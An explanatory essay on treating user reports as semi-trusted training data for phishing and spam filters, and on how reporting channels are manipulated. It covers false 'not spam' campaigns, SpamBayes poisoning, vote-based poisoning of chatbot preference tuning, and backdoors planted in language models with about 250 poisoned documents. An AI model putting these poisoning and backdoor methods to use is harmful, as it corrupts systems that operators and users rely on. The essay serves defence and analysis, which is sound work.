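# User Feedback as Semi-Trusted Training Data for Deployed Classifiers

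## What user reports are for and why they are only partly trusted

A classifier is a program that sorts items into a few fixed categories. A spam filter, for example, sorts messages into the inbox or the spam folder. Other classifiers detect abusive comments, fake accounts, malicious files, or phishing, which is mail that tricks people into handing over passwords or money. Most services that run a classifier give users a button for disagreeing with it. Pressing the button creates a report, which is a user's statement that the classifier was wrong, or right, about one item. Operators want reports because a classifier gets worse without fresh examples, but they have to handle reports with care because many are mistaken and a few come from the people the classifier is meant to stop.

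### How a classifier learns, and what its mistakes cost

Engineers usually build modern classifiers through supervised learning rather than writing the rules by hand. They collect examples, attach the right answer to each (its label), and run a training algorithm on the collection. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to minimise a loss function (NIST, 2025), which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. The labels are the algorithm's only source of right answers, so training on wrong labels produces a wrong model.

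A trained model usually outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, the score at which the system acts. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails that a model scores at 0.99 and 0.51 for spam. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. A harmless item wrongly flagged is a false positive, and a harmful item wrongly let through is a false negative. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

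The right balance between false positives and false negatives depends on how much harm each does. *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018) explains that Gmail's users mind losing an important message far more than deleting an occasional piece of spam, so its engineers accepted a false negative rate of 0.1% to get the false positive rate down to 0.05%. Missing a phishing message is more serious, since the victim can lose a bank account. But a phishing filter still can't block every doubtful message, because phishing is rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 is phishing and the filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones. Out of a million messages, 100 are phishing, and the filter blocks about 500 harmless ones. Even if it catches every attack, about five out of six blocked messages are mistakes.

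### Why a deployed classifier decays

*Challenges faced while training an AI to combat abuse*, another post in Bursztein's series, explains that a phishing classifier needs new training data because people redesign phishing pages to get past it, whereas a cat classifier can keep its old pictures for as long as cats look like cats. The post reports that 97% of the malicious attachments Gmail blocked on one day differed from those it had blocked the day before. Most were variations on recent attacks, which a model that generalises well and is retrained regularly can still catch.

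The technical name for the problem is concept drift. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, define it as a change in P(x, y), the joint probability of an item's features x and its true class y. Such a change can come from P(x) or P(y|x). P(x) changes when different messages start to arrive, such as when phishers move from fake bank notices to fake parcel notices. P(y|x) changes when the likely class of similar-looking messages changes. For example, an invoice with a QR code may be nearly always harmless one year and usually a fraud the next. This makes the old training examples misleading as well as incomplete, because a classifier trained on them learns the wrong label for such messages.

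The rate of decay varies widely. *DRIFT* (2026) tested three detectors of the web addresses that malware generates automatically, training each on one year's data and testing it on later years. Models trained on 2023 data started with low error rates but degraded rapidly within one or two years, so retraining once helped only for a limited time. By contrast, *PP3D* (2025), a detector that recognises scam web pages by their appearance, still caught 97.8% of attacks collected well after its training data, at a false positive rate of 1%. An operator can't know in advance how fast its own classifier will decay, so it needs a steady supply of recent labelled examples, at least to measure the decay.

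### What reports add

Having staff label randomly chosen messages is a slow way to get recent examples when errors are rare. If one delivered message in 1,000 is phishing that the filter missed, a team that checks 500 random messages a day will find one such message about every other day. Users collectively read nearly every message, so they can report the missed phishing directly.

Users can also report attacks quickly. In *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a large company added a report button to the mail program of about 21,000 employees and sent out simulated phishing emails. The rate of reporting did not fall over 15 months. About 10% of the reports on a simulated message arrived within five minutes of its delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. In the last five months, employees also filed 918 reports of genuine phishing, from which the researchers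 traced 252 large campaigns (masses of near-identical messages from one source) comprising 28,830 emails. The campaigns averaged about 114 emails each, so a single good report can lead the operator to about a hundred others.

User reports also draw on knowledge that only the recipient has. A clerk knows that the firm has never dealt with a certain supplier, or that the director doesn't sign emails "Kind regards". In *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection*, Wash, Nthala and Rader (2021) surveyed 297 people across the United States about a phishing email each had encountered, and concluded that ordinary users bring knowledge to the task that is unavailable to technical controls and IT experts. This knowledge also helps when a filter blocks a genuine message. Someone waiting for a lease, for example, can confirm that a strange-looking email from a new landlord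 is real.

There is some direct evidence that user feedback improves filters. *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance* (Cormack and Mojdeh) compared a personal filter, trained only on user feedback, with three leading commercial filters that did not use it. The personal filter did substantially better on two streams of email. This result slightly overstates the benefit of feedback in general, because a personal filter learns from only one person, while a shared filter is also exposed to other users' mistakes and malice. *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, 2009) calls user feedback vital to the shared filters of services like Yahoo! Mail and Gmail, but notes that most users supply very little of it. The users who do report therefore influence how mail is filtered for many who don't.

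### Why a report can't simply become a label

Many reports are wrong. At the company that Lain and colleagues studied, employees filed 7,191 reports on mail other than the simulations. Of these, 3,531 concerned harmless messages and 2,371 concerned spam or unwanted newsletters, which leaves about 18% for phishing and other malicious mail. Lain and colleagues put the average accuracy of reports much higher, at 68%, or 79% if spam counts as a correct report, but those averages evidently include the simulated messages, where every report is correct by construction. In most organisations, more than 90% of reported emails turn out to be false alarms, according to *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Defender blog that introduces a language-model agent for sorting such reports. Microsoft has a product to sell, but the implied share of correct reports, under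 10%, isn't wildly out of line with the 18%. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man's *Suspicious Email Reporting Service* found malicious links in 111 of the 163 emails that people forwarded to it in September 2026. Forwarding a message to a public agency takes more effort than pressing a button, which may account for part of the gap.

People who are right most of the time can still produce reports that are mostly wrong, because a good filter makes far fewer errors than they do. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) cites error rates of 3% to 7% for people who sort mail on request, and less than 0.5% for a very good spam filter on a carefully labelled test collection. If a filter misclassifies 5 of 1,000 messages, a person misclassifies 50, and their errors are unrelated, the person will wrongly contradict the filter about 50 times and rightly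 contradict it about 5 times. The filter is then right in roughly ten out of eleven disagreements, even though the person classifies 95% of all the messages correctly. Real users choose what to report and don't sort everything, so the exact ratio won't carry over, but the share of complaints that are correct should still fall as the filter improves.

The absence of a report is no more reliable as a label than a report. Cormack and Kołcz suspect that treating every unreported message as harmless produces labels with even higher error rates than those of people who sort mail on request.

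Some disagreements come from differences in definition or preference rather than from error. The test collections that Cormack and Kołcz used defined spam as unwanted mail sent indiscriminately by somebody with no current relationship to the recipient. Users don't keep to that definition when they report mail, and *Challenges faced while training an AI to combat abuse* says that countless Gmail users mark as spam a mailing list that they joined years ago and have lost interest in. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) examined messages that different people could reasonably judge either way, and found that even an optimal filter must do badly on them unless it accounts for individual preferences. Phishing is defined more sharply than spam, by whether a message impersonates somebody, but the 2,371 reports of spam and newsletters in the company study suggest that users of a phishing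 button don't keep to its definition either.

Some reports are also deliberately false. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) recounts that spammers have reported large amounts of their own spam to Gmail as "not spam". International guidelines published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) count the deliberate corruption of user feedback as data poisoning, which means putting examples or labels into training data to change what a model learns.

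### Semi-trusted input and influence on training

Reports with these properties are a semi-trusted input. They are useful on the whole, but any one of them may be wrong or hostile, so they are subject to checks and limits before they have any effect. Semi-trusted input falls between two other kinds of input.

The operator's own labels are fully trusted. The operator knows who its reviewers are, gives them all the same written definition, and can have a second person repeat their work. Reviewers still make mistakes, but the system uses their answer as the label. The content that the classifier examines is untrusted, because anyone can send it, even without an account. A phishing filter has to read an email to judge it, but a line in the email saying that the company's security team approved it is not evidence that the email is safe. User reports are partly trusted. A report comes from an account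 with a history, and usually from somebody who wants the filter to work, so the system treats it as evidence for a label but not as the label itself.

The second distinction is between influence on training and direct model modification. Influence on training means changing a model only by changing the examples it later learns from. For example, a user reports a fake parcel notice, the operator's process confirms it, the message joins the training data as phishing, and next week's model gives similar notices a higher score. Direct model modification means changing a model's weights, thresholds or rules without an intermediate step that the operator controls. A click on "not phishing" would do this if it added the sender to an approved list for every mailbox. NIST similarly distinguishes attackers with "training data control", who can insert or alter examples, from those with "model control",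 who can alter the model's parameters.

User reports can still do harm when they influence a classifier only indirectly, through its training data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Machine learning principles* that retraining on user feedback lets "possibly untrusted sources" change a model's logic, and advises operators to treat each retrained model as a new one. Because reports are collected as training examples before they change the model, the operator has time to inspect the collection, remove examples or restore it to an earlier state.

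### The running example

The rest of the discussion uses one invented example. A phishing filter serves 1 million mail accounts. The operator retrains it weekly on 200,000 labelled messages, with new messages replacing the oldest. Each day, users file 4,000 "missed phishing" reports about messages the filter let through and 1,000 "wrongly blocked" reports about messages it stopped. Reviewers can check 500 reports a day. One attacker controls 200 of the accounts and wants the filter to let certain messages through. The example does not specify what share of the honest reports is correct, because the measured shares vary so widely.

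Reviewers can therefore see one report in ten, and software has to handle the remaining 4,500 a day. If the operator used each report as a label for a different message, a week's 35,000 reports would make up 17.5% of the training set, and 40 days' reports would fill it.

The attacker's 200 accounts are only 0.02% of the total, but they could still be a serious threat because few users file reports. At most 0.5% of accounts report anything on a given day, and "wrongly blocked" reports, the kind that would help the attacker, are the less common kind. If each of the 200 accounts filed one such report a day, together they would add a fifth of the usual daily number. At five a day each, they would equal it.

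### From the button to the new model

A user of this service opens a message about an undelivered parcel, notices that the link leads somewhere odd, and presses "missed phishing".

When a user reports a message, the system first stores the message, the account, the time and the kind of report, without changing the filter. It then groups the message with near-identical ones, so that forty reports about the same parcel notice become evidence about one campaign. It weights each report by how often the account's earlier reports proved right, and caps how much any one account, or any set of accounts that appear to act together, can contribute to the total. If the evidence is contested or the stakes are high, the case goes to review and takes up one of the day's 500 places. Finally, the parcel notice gets the label "phishing" or "harmless", or it gets no label and stays out of the training data.

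Retraining at the end of the week produces a candidate model from the updated set of 200,000 messages. Testing measures the candidate on a trusted set, a small collection of examples that the operator has labelled by its own process and that user reports cannot alter. Testing also includes a shadow run, in which the candidate scores live mail beside the current model while the system ignores its decisions. The candidate starts to block mail only when it is released, and the operator keeps the old model and data in case it has to go back to them.

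## How reporting channels are manipulated

The user who reported the fake parcel notice was trying to help. The attacker in the running example can use the same two buttons from 200 accounts, and can also send mail for other people to report. The damage depends on the attacker's goals, resources, and knowledge of the filter and the mail that passes through it.

### The attacker's goals, means and knowledge

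The most obvious goal is to get harmful mail delivered. The attacker sends phishing messages to the 200 accounts, the filter blocks them, and each account files a "wrongly blocked" report. If those reports became labels, the filter would learn to treat such messages as harmless. An attacker could also file false "missed phishing" reports to get someone else's harmless mail blocked, such as a competitor's invoices. An attacker may also want to make the filter useless. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, point out that when enough genuine mail lands in the spam folder, people either switch the filter off or keep searching the folder, and they see more spam either way.

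Nelson and colleagues also give the standard vocabulary for these attacks. A causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack only sends mail and observes how the filter classifies it, for example by rewording a phishing message until it gets through. An integrity violation lets harmful items pass, and an availability violation blocks harmless ones. An attack can also be targeted at one kind of message or indiscriminate. Manipulating reports is a causative attack, and it is much harder to notice when targeted. An indiscriminate attack raises the filter's overall error rate, but an attack on one company's invoices may change only a few dozen decisions among millions.

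Attackers manipulate reporting channels through accounts, content and patience. They can create accounts, buy them or steal them. According to Bursztein, the limits that services place on each account and internet address have fed a black market where both are routinely sold. Stolen accounts are especially useful for false reporting because each comes with a real person's history. Attackers also write the mail, so they choose what the filter will learn from it, whoever reports it. A patient attacker can file accurate reports for months to build up a good record before filing false ones, or spread the false ones thinly over many weekly retrainings. Patience helps less against systems that update quickly, such as some detectors of attempts to make a chatbot break its rules.

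An attacker's knowledge of the victim's mail can range from only its language to the exact text of a message that will arrive next week. Researchers grade knowledge of the model separately. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, a grey-box attacker knows some of the details, and a black-box attacker can only submit items and see the results. The attacker in the running example is a black-box attacker, but can still check every week whether the last batch of reports had any effect, because each of the 200 accounts shows whether a message reached the inbox.

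### False "not spam" reports

Spammers run campaigns to report their own spam to Gmail as "not spam". Bursztein counted at least four large ones between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, and attributes such attempts to some of the most advanced spammer groups. He calls this model skewing, an attempt to shift the boundary that the classifier has learned between good and bad items. His post is good evidence that capable attackers think false reports are worth the effort, but he doesn't say how many accounts took part or whether any campaign changed what Gmail delivered.

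In 2010 Microsoft sued a Connecticut man and several companies over what it believed to be one of the largest spam attacks on Hotmail, its webmail service. *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010) describes Microsoft's allegation that the defendants opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand. Online Media Daily's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* reports that, according to the complaint, the defendants used the accounts to move up to 200,000 of their own messages a day out of junk folders. An associate then allegedly cited the resulting statistics to Microsoft as proof that people wanted the mail, and persuaded the company to unblock it.

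These are one party's allegations, and the main defendant did not respond to a request for comment, but Microsoft had little reason to invent a story in which it was deceived. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) took the case as a warning to developers whose filters learn from users. The case is also a warning that human review is a safeguard only if reviewers look at the messages themselves. By Microsoft's account, the false reports did their damage when somebody at the company accepted the totals, in a conversation, as evidence of what recipients wanted.

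Attackers can also use existing accounts instead of opening new ones. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers used bots to control other people's accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The false votes kept the provider from recognising the spammers' internet addresses, so the spammers could keep using them for longer. The researchers built a detection method that flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. The owners of some of these accounts presumably still used them and sometimes filed honest reports.

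Some false reports come from ordinary businesses. Companies that email sales pitches to strangers have used "warm-up" services to build a good reputation for a new address. According to GMass, which sells mass-mailing software, such a tool sends mail to cooperating accounts, opens it there, replies to some of it and marks it as "not spam". GMass has closed its own warm-up service because many mail providers now forbid the practice. Growbots, another sales-mail company, switched off warm-up for Gmail because Google treated it as a breach of the terms for connecting to its systems, but said it would keep the feature for other providers, such as Outlook. An operator that looks only for criminals would miss this manipulation, since the sender may be selling a real product and the reporting accounts may belong to paying customers.

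### Reports as a weapon against other people

Users can also report harmless content to get it removed, which Bursztein calls feedback weaponization. Attackers may want to damage a competitor, take revenge or cover their own tracks, among other motives. Bursztein shows a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor, and describes a group from the message board 4chan who left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to push down the CNN app in the Google and Apple app stores. Star ratings aren't classifier labels, but they have the same weakness, because a service that treats them as evidence of quality can't easily tell a campaign from a change of opinion.

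People usually manipulate reporting channels on social networks through mass reporting, where many accounts report the same person for breaking the rules. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Reporting for Duty* examined a Pakistan-based network that used mass reporting to silence critics of Islam and of Pakistan. In August 2020 Facebook suspended 453 Facebook accounts, 107 Instagram accounts, 103 pages and 78 groups that belonged to the network.

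A more recent case suggests that attackers may not need large numbers if they can plant evidence. Dismislab's *Send. Unsent. Suspended* investigated five journalists and activists in Bangladesh who lost their Facebook accounts on 21 and 22 May 2026. All five described much the same events. An unfamiliar profile sent them messages and withdrew them almost at once, and soon afterwards Meta, Facebook's owner, suspended the recipient. Meta's stated reason was adult sexual solicitation in three cases and human exploitation in another. Dismislab found online tutorials that describe the same trick, which ends with the attacker reporting the planted conversation to Meta. One journalist lost her account again on 30 June, after another message from the same profile, and recovered it on 10 July.

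A Facebook network that calls itself Crack Platoon Bangladesh Cyberforce claimed responsibility for a wider campaign of this kind. Dismislab had earlier linked the network to coordinated negative reviews of news organisations' pages. Dismislab could not verify the claim or establish whether reports, automatic moderation or both had led to the suspensions. Meta did not answer Dismislab's questions. The five accounts agree closely enough to make manipulation likely, but the exact steps from message to suspension are still inferred.

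Planting evidence would also work against a mail filter. An attacker who wanted a competitor's invoices blocked could send phishing messages that imitate them, and every "missed phishing" report about those messages would be true.

### Poison that honest users carry

In 2008, Nelson and colleagues showed how much an attacker can achieve with only true reports by attacking SpamBayes, a free spam filter that had been downloaded more than 700,000 times. Their setting resembles the running example: an organisation filters mail for many people and retrains regularly, perhaps every week, on the mail they receive. The attacker cannot influence labels and can only send messages, all of which enter the training data as spam. These messages can contain any text in the body, but the attacker cannot freely choose the headers.

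The simplest attack message contains a huge list of ordinary words. One version used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, because they include the slang and misspellings found in real mail. This version worked better. People who receive such a message correctly mark it as spam, and the damage comes from what SpamBayes learns from that label.

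SpamBayes gives every word a score between 0 and 1. Apart from a correction for words that it has rarely seen, the score of a word w is

score(w) = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of the spam in the training data that contains w, and h is the share of the harmless mail that contains it. A word that occurs only in spam scores 1 and a word that occurs only in harmless mail scores 0. To judge a new message, SpamBayes combines the scores of up to 150 of its words, choosing those furthest from 0.5, and files the message as harmless, unsure or spam.

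Suppose the training data consist of 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 harmless ones, and a client's surname occurs in 5 of the harmless messages and in no spam. Its score is 0. Then 101 attack messages arrive that contain the surname among thousands of other words, and users correctly mark them as spam. The surname now occurs in 101 of 5,101 spam messages, or about 2%, compared with 0.1% of the harmless ones, so its score rises to 0.95. A common word's score changes much less. If "meeting" occurs in 20% of harmless mail and 2% of spam, the same attack raises its score only from 0.09 to 0.16. Most of the damage therefore comes through rare words, such as names and project titles, because the filter has few other examples of them.

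In the experiment, 101 attack messages made up about 1% of a training set of 10,000. With the Usenet word list, they caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that most people would gain nothing from using the filter at that error rate.

The 1% figure understates the attack's size because the attack messages were very long. Nelson and colleagues point out that when the Usenet attack made up 2% of the messages, it contained about 6.4 times as many words as the entire original training set. A filter that learned from only the first few hundred words of each message would presumably have been affected much less. SpamBayes also relied entirely on word statistics, while other filters of the time, such as SpamAssassin, used a similar learner as one component among several.

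A second attack in the same work needs far fewer words, because the attacker knows something about the message to be blocked. In Nelson and colleagues' example, a contractor who wants to stop a client from receiving rival bids sends the client spam containing the names of competing companies, their products and their employees. They tested this focused attack on 20 genuine messages, with a training set of 5,000. When the attacker sent 300 messages and guessed only 30% of the words in the target, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, it misclassified the target 32% of the time. The focused attack is also harder to defend against, since one defence they tried caught every dictionary attack message but could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam.

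An attacker can write phishing messages that teach the filter something besides the fact that they are phishing, then rely on honest employees to report them. This requires none of the 200 accounts in the running example. The employees' records remain good because their reports are correct, and a reviewer who checks a reported message will confirm that it is phishing. The poisoned message then enters the training data with the operator's approval. Measures that check whether reporters are honest can't stop this attack, because nobody has filed a false report.

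A mild version of this may happen without anyone planning it. Phishers copy the wording of real banks and delivery companies to deceive their victims, and each correctly labelled copy gives the filter another example of that wording labelled "phishing". The filter may start to block real notices from these companies unless the training data also contain plenty of them.

### Poisoning by upvote and downvote

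Chatbots collect reports too, usually through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Developers can use the votes for preference tuning, which is further training that makes a language model favor the kinds of answers people liked over the kinds they disliked. A chatbot isn't a classifier, but experiments on preference tuning are a fairly direct test of how much someone with only an ordinary user's access can change a model.

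*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker chooses what to ask and how to vote, but that the model always writes the answer. The attacker therefore can't put false statements into the training data directly, and must instead find requests that sometimes produce the desired answer, then reward that answer when it appears. The researchers worked mainly with Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B, a model of the same size. Their standard training set had 2,000 examples. The attacker supplied 200 of them (10%), and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preference data.

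With ordinary user access, the attack worked well on multiple-choice questions. Hillel and colleagues tried to get the model to treat an animal they had invented as real. The model chose the false statement about the animal 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news the rate reached about 81%, but the model already chose the false headline 34% of the time without poisoned data.

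When the researchers instead asked open questions about the invented animal or the false news, the model went back to its original answers, even after training on up to 5,000 examples with as many as 40% poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The exception was insecure programming, where the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of its open answers after the standard attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model do more of something it already does some of the time than to get it to adopt a new fact that contradicts its earlier training. If the same holds for filters, false reports should have the most effect on messages that already score close to the threshold.

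In the same work, Hillel and colleagues report much higher figures, 97% on multiple choice and 93% on open questions, from an experiment in which the attacker could write training examples directly, which no ordinary user can do. They ran it to find an upper limit on what preference tuning can teach a model. The gap between 93% and the weak results from voting on open questions shows how much protection comes from letting users vote on answers but not write them. Neither form of the attack noticeably reduced the model's score on a short test of general knowledge, so a routine quality check would not have revealed it.

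The results for ordinary users also warrant caution. The researchers simulated the users' votes and did not attack a live service, which might have removed suspicious feedback before training. The effect also depended on the training method. With direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, the reported effect was about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open questions. This looks considerably weaker than the main results, although Hillel and colleagues call it comparable.

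A phishing filter is in one respect easier to attack than a chatbot. The attacker can write a message and then file the report on it, while Hillel and colleagues' attacker had to wait for the model to produce the right text. But the mail attacker has a disadvantage after filing the report, because the operator decides whether it becomes a label.

### Why a small share of the data can be enough

One person could easily cast 200 votes, which at a large service would be far less than 10% of the feedback. Hillel and colleagues used the false financial news to test whether honest data dilutes the poison, and found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time.

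Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on a far larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed poisoned documents into the training text to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a trigger phrase. Here, the behaviour was producing gibberish. The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and for the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data.

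The pattern also held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned already trained models, which is closer to how an operator retrains on user feedback. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

For the phishing filter, 250 examples would be 0.125% of the training set, or little more than one successful false report from each of the attacker's 200 accounts. A small percentage is therefore not reassuring, but 250 is not an estimate of how many examples an attack on a phishing filter would need. Souly and colleagues studied language models and a narrow class of backdoors, and they let the attacker edit the poisoned examples freely, whereas a reporter needs the operator to accept each label. They did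 not test whether backdoors planted in the initial training survive the later training that turns the model into a chatbot. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. An operator that keeps replacing old messages with new ones might get some of that benefit automatically if the attacker stops.

Dilution probably fails here because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't train the model to stop responding to the trigger. Hillel and colleagues explain their own result similarly, saying that ordinary feedback mostly concerns other matters and so can't cancel the false votes. SpamBayes scores follow the same pattern. A hundred attack messages greatly changed the score of a surname that occurred in five harmless messages, but barely changed the score of a word that occurred in a thousand.

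If this is right, the difficulty of an attack depends on how much honest evidence there is about its target. An attacker who wants the filter to accept all fake parcel notices has to outweigh thousands of correct labels, but one who wants it to accept messages with one unusual feature, or to block a small firm that few users hear from, may have almost none to outweigh.

### How realistic the threat is

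People who run filters have doubted this research from the start. Justin Mason, who created SpamAssassin, shared the work of Nelson and colleagues on the SpamBayes mailing list soon after it appeared. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, noted that it closely resembled a 2004 technical report, and reported not having seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. Mason also wondered how large the attack messages had to be, and suggested limiting the number of words a filter learns from each one. Even so, Mason thought one of the proposed defences might be worth building.

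Raff, Benaroch and Farris make a broader criticism in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025). They treat risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost, and put the probability of poisoning close to zero for a typical company. They call poisoning "unrealistic" when the attacker has little or partial knowledge of the model, and "impractical" even when the attacker knows everything, since someone with that much access usually has easier ways to do harm. They searched for real cases, mostly in a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE, and found none of poisoning by an attacker with limited knowledge. They also argue that companies can prevent most poisoning by tracking who labels their data and reverting to older data when something goes wrong.

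This usefully corrects laboratory work that lets the attacker rewrite training data at will. It applies less to user reports, because Raff and colleagues left out attacks that people carry out without machine learning. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught, through conversation, to post racist messages. False reporting is usually this kind of attack. People press buttons, or write simple programs that press them, and the Gmail, Hotmail and Facebook campaigns needed nothing more. Raff and colleagues consider it difficult for an attacker to poison data by getting hired as a labeller. A report button makes it much easier to get a similar position, since anyone who can open an account can offer evidence for labels. Their ratings are for the average company, and they say that a particular organisation may face more danger. This is surely true of a large mail provider,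 whose filter costs spammers money every day.

The two sides are partly talking about different attacks. Good evidence from several companies over more than a decade shows that people file false reports in bulk, including both "not spam" votes and reports meant to silence somebody. The evidence for messages designed to poison a filter through honest reports is experimental, and none of the field cases described here involved one. Mason's observation about dictionary attacks is therefore compatible with Bursztein's about false reports.

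There is much less evidence about how often manipulation succeeds. Operators seldom publish their failures, and a successful targeted attack would leave few traces, so the lack of known cases doesn't prove that such attacks are rare. But spammers also have a plausible reason to avoid poisoning the training data. Rewording a message until it passes the filter gives a result the same day, while poisoning has no effect until the next retraining and can fail if the operator notices. This reasoning applies only to attackers who want their own mail delivered. Someone who wants a rival's invoices blocked can't reword them, and has to change how the filter classifies them.

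## Deciding what a report may change

What reports can change limits how much an attacker with 200 accounts can gain. The operator decides this when designing the system, sometimes without realizing it. For example, an engineer who sorts the review queue by number of complaints, or feeds complaint counts into the model, gives every user some control over the filter. The table lists what a report could change in the phishing filter.

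| What a report could change | People affected | How fast | Can the operator undo it? | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reporter's own filter | The reporter | At once | Yes, by deleting the personal setting | Allow, except for confirmed phishing |
| The verdict on one message | Everyone who received it | Within minutes | Partly: the message can go back, but a stolen password can't | Allow after a check |
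| The review queue | Reviewers, and users whose cases wait | At once | Yes, but the reviewers have lost the time | Allow, with a cap per account |
| A training label | All accounts | At the next weekly retraining | Yes, by correcting the label and retraining | Only through the labelling process |
| An example's weight in training | All accounts | At the next weekly retraining | Yes, in the same way, if anyone notices | Only within fixed limits |
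| The decision threshold | All accounts | At once | The number, yes; decisions already made, no | Never |
| The test data | All accounts, through the choice of model | At the next release | Only by retesting every model released since | Never |
| The model's weights, directly | All accounts | At once | Only by restoring an earlier version | Never |

Reports have to affect the review queue because reviewers learn about mistakes from them, but the queue has only 500 places a day and fills quickly. If each of the attacker's accounts filed five false reports a day, they would make up 1,000 of the 6,000 reports arriving. If reviewers picked cases at random, about 83 of their daily checks would go to these false reports.

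An example's weight is easier to overlook. This weight, which is separate from the model's own weights, determines how much a mistake on that example counts in training. A message with a weight of 50 counts as much as 50 ordinary ones. An engineer might set the weight to the number of reports, reasonably thinking that widely reported attacks matter most. An attacker could then send out a phishing imitation of a rival's invoices and report it from 200 accounts. The label would be correct, but the message would count as much as 200 ordinary ones.

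### Routes that designers overlook

Few designers would knowingly let users set the threshold or edit the model, but some ordinary engineering choices have nearly the same effect.

Suppose the filter's inputs include the number of recent "wrongly blocked" reports about a sender, because senders with many such reports have usually turned out to be harmless. In a simple model, the phishing score is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a weighted sum of the message's features. If the text and links of a phishing message give z = 3, its score is 0.95. If each report lowers z by 0.1, nine false reports bring z down to 2.1 and the score to 0.89, and a filter with a threshold of 0.9 delivers the message. The attacker has not changed any labels or model weights, so checks on labels would find nothing, and the attack works without waiting for retraining. Honest past reports make the attack more effective, because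 training gives the count more weight if it has been a good predictor. The operator can keep much of the count's benefit by including only the reports that its own process has confirmed.

Complaints can also control the threshold. An operator might raise it automatically whenever "wrongly blocked" complaints exceed the usual 1,000 a day. If the attacker adds 1,000 false complaints a day, the threshold rises and honest complaints fall, since the filter blocks less harmless mail. But the false complaints continue, so the total stays above 1,000 until honest complaints reach zero, and the rule keeps raising the threshold until the filter blocks almost nothing.

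Reported messages are a poor basis for choosing the threshold even when every user is honest. Users see the phishing in their inboxes but may never look at blocked mail, so the ratio of 4,000 "missed phishing" reports to 1,000 "wrongly blocked" ones partly reflects what people notice. A random sample of the filter's decisions, labeled by reviewers, is a better basis. Raff and colleagues recommend such random audits whether or not an operator expects attacks, partly because they put a statistical upper limit on the share of decisions that could be attacks.

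The most damaging mistake is to build the test set from reports. Suppose a test set of 2,000 reported messages includes 100 of the attacker's phishing messages, labeled "harmless". A sound model and a poisoned one each make 20 mistakes on the other 1,900. The sound model also blocks the attacker's 100 messages, which count as errors because of the false labels, so its measured error rate is 6%. The poisoned model lets those messages through and has a measured error rate of 1%, so the operator releases it instead of the sound model.

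An associate of the Hotmail spammers allegedly exploited a human version of these routes by citing report statistics to persuade Microsoft to unblock their mail. Bursztein advises against letting feedback trigger penalties directly, and recommends that operators first check whether it is authentic and combine it with other signals. The same advice applies when feedback can unblock mail. Operators can find these loops by listing every program that reads the report database and tracing where its output goes.

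### Biba's model: no flow from low trust to high

One of the oldest models in computer security works by following reads and writes. Kenneth Biba set it out for the US Air Force in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Earlier models aimed to keep information secret, while Biba's aims to protect it from sabotage. Biba distinguishes direct threats, such as a knife attack, from indirect ones, such as poisoned food. On a computer, a direct threat is a program that overwrites protected data, and an indirect threat is bad data that a trustworthy program then uses. Data poisoning is an indirect threat, since the retraining program works as its engineers intended but uses bad data.

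Biba gives every program s and every piece of data o an integrity level, il(s) or il(o). Data get a higher level if corrupting them would do more harm, and programs get a higher level if their users are more trustworthy. The best-known version of the model, the strict integrity policy, has two main rules:

- s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o)
- s may modify o only if il(o) ≤ il(s)

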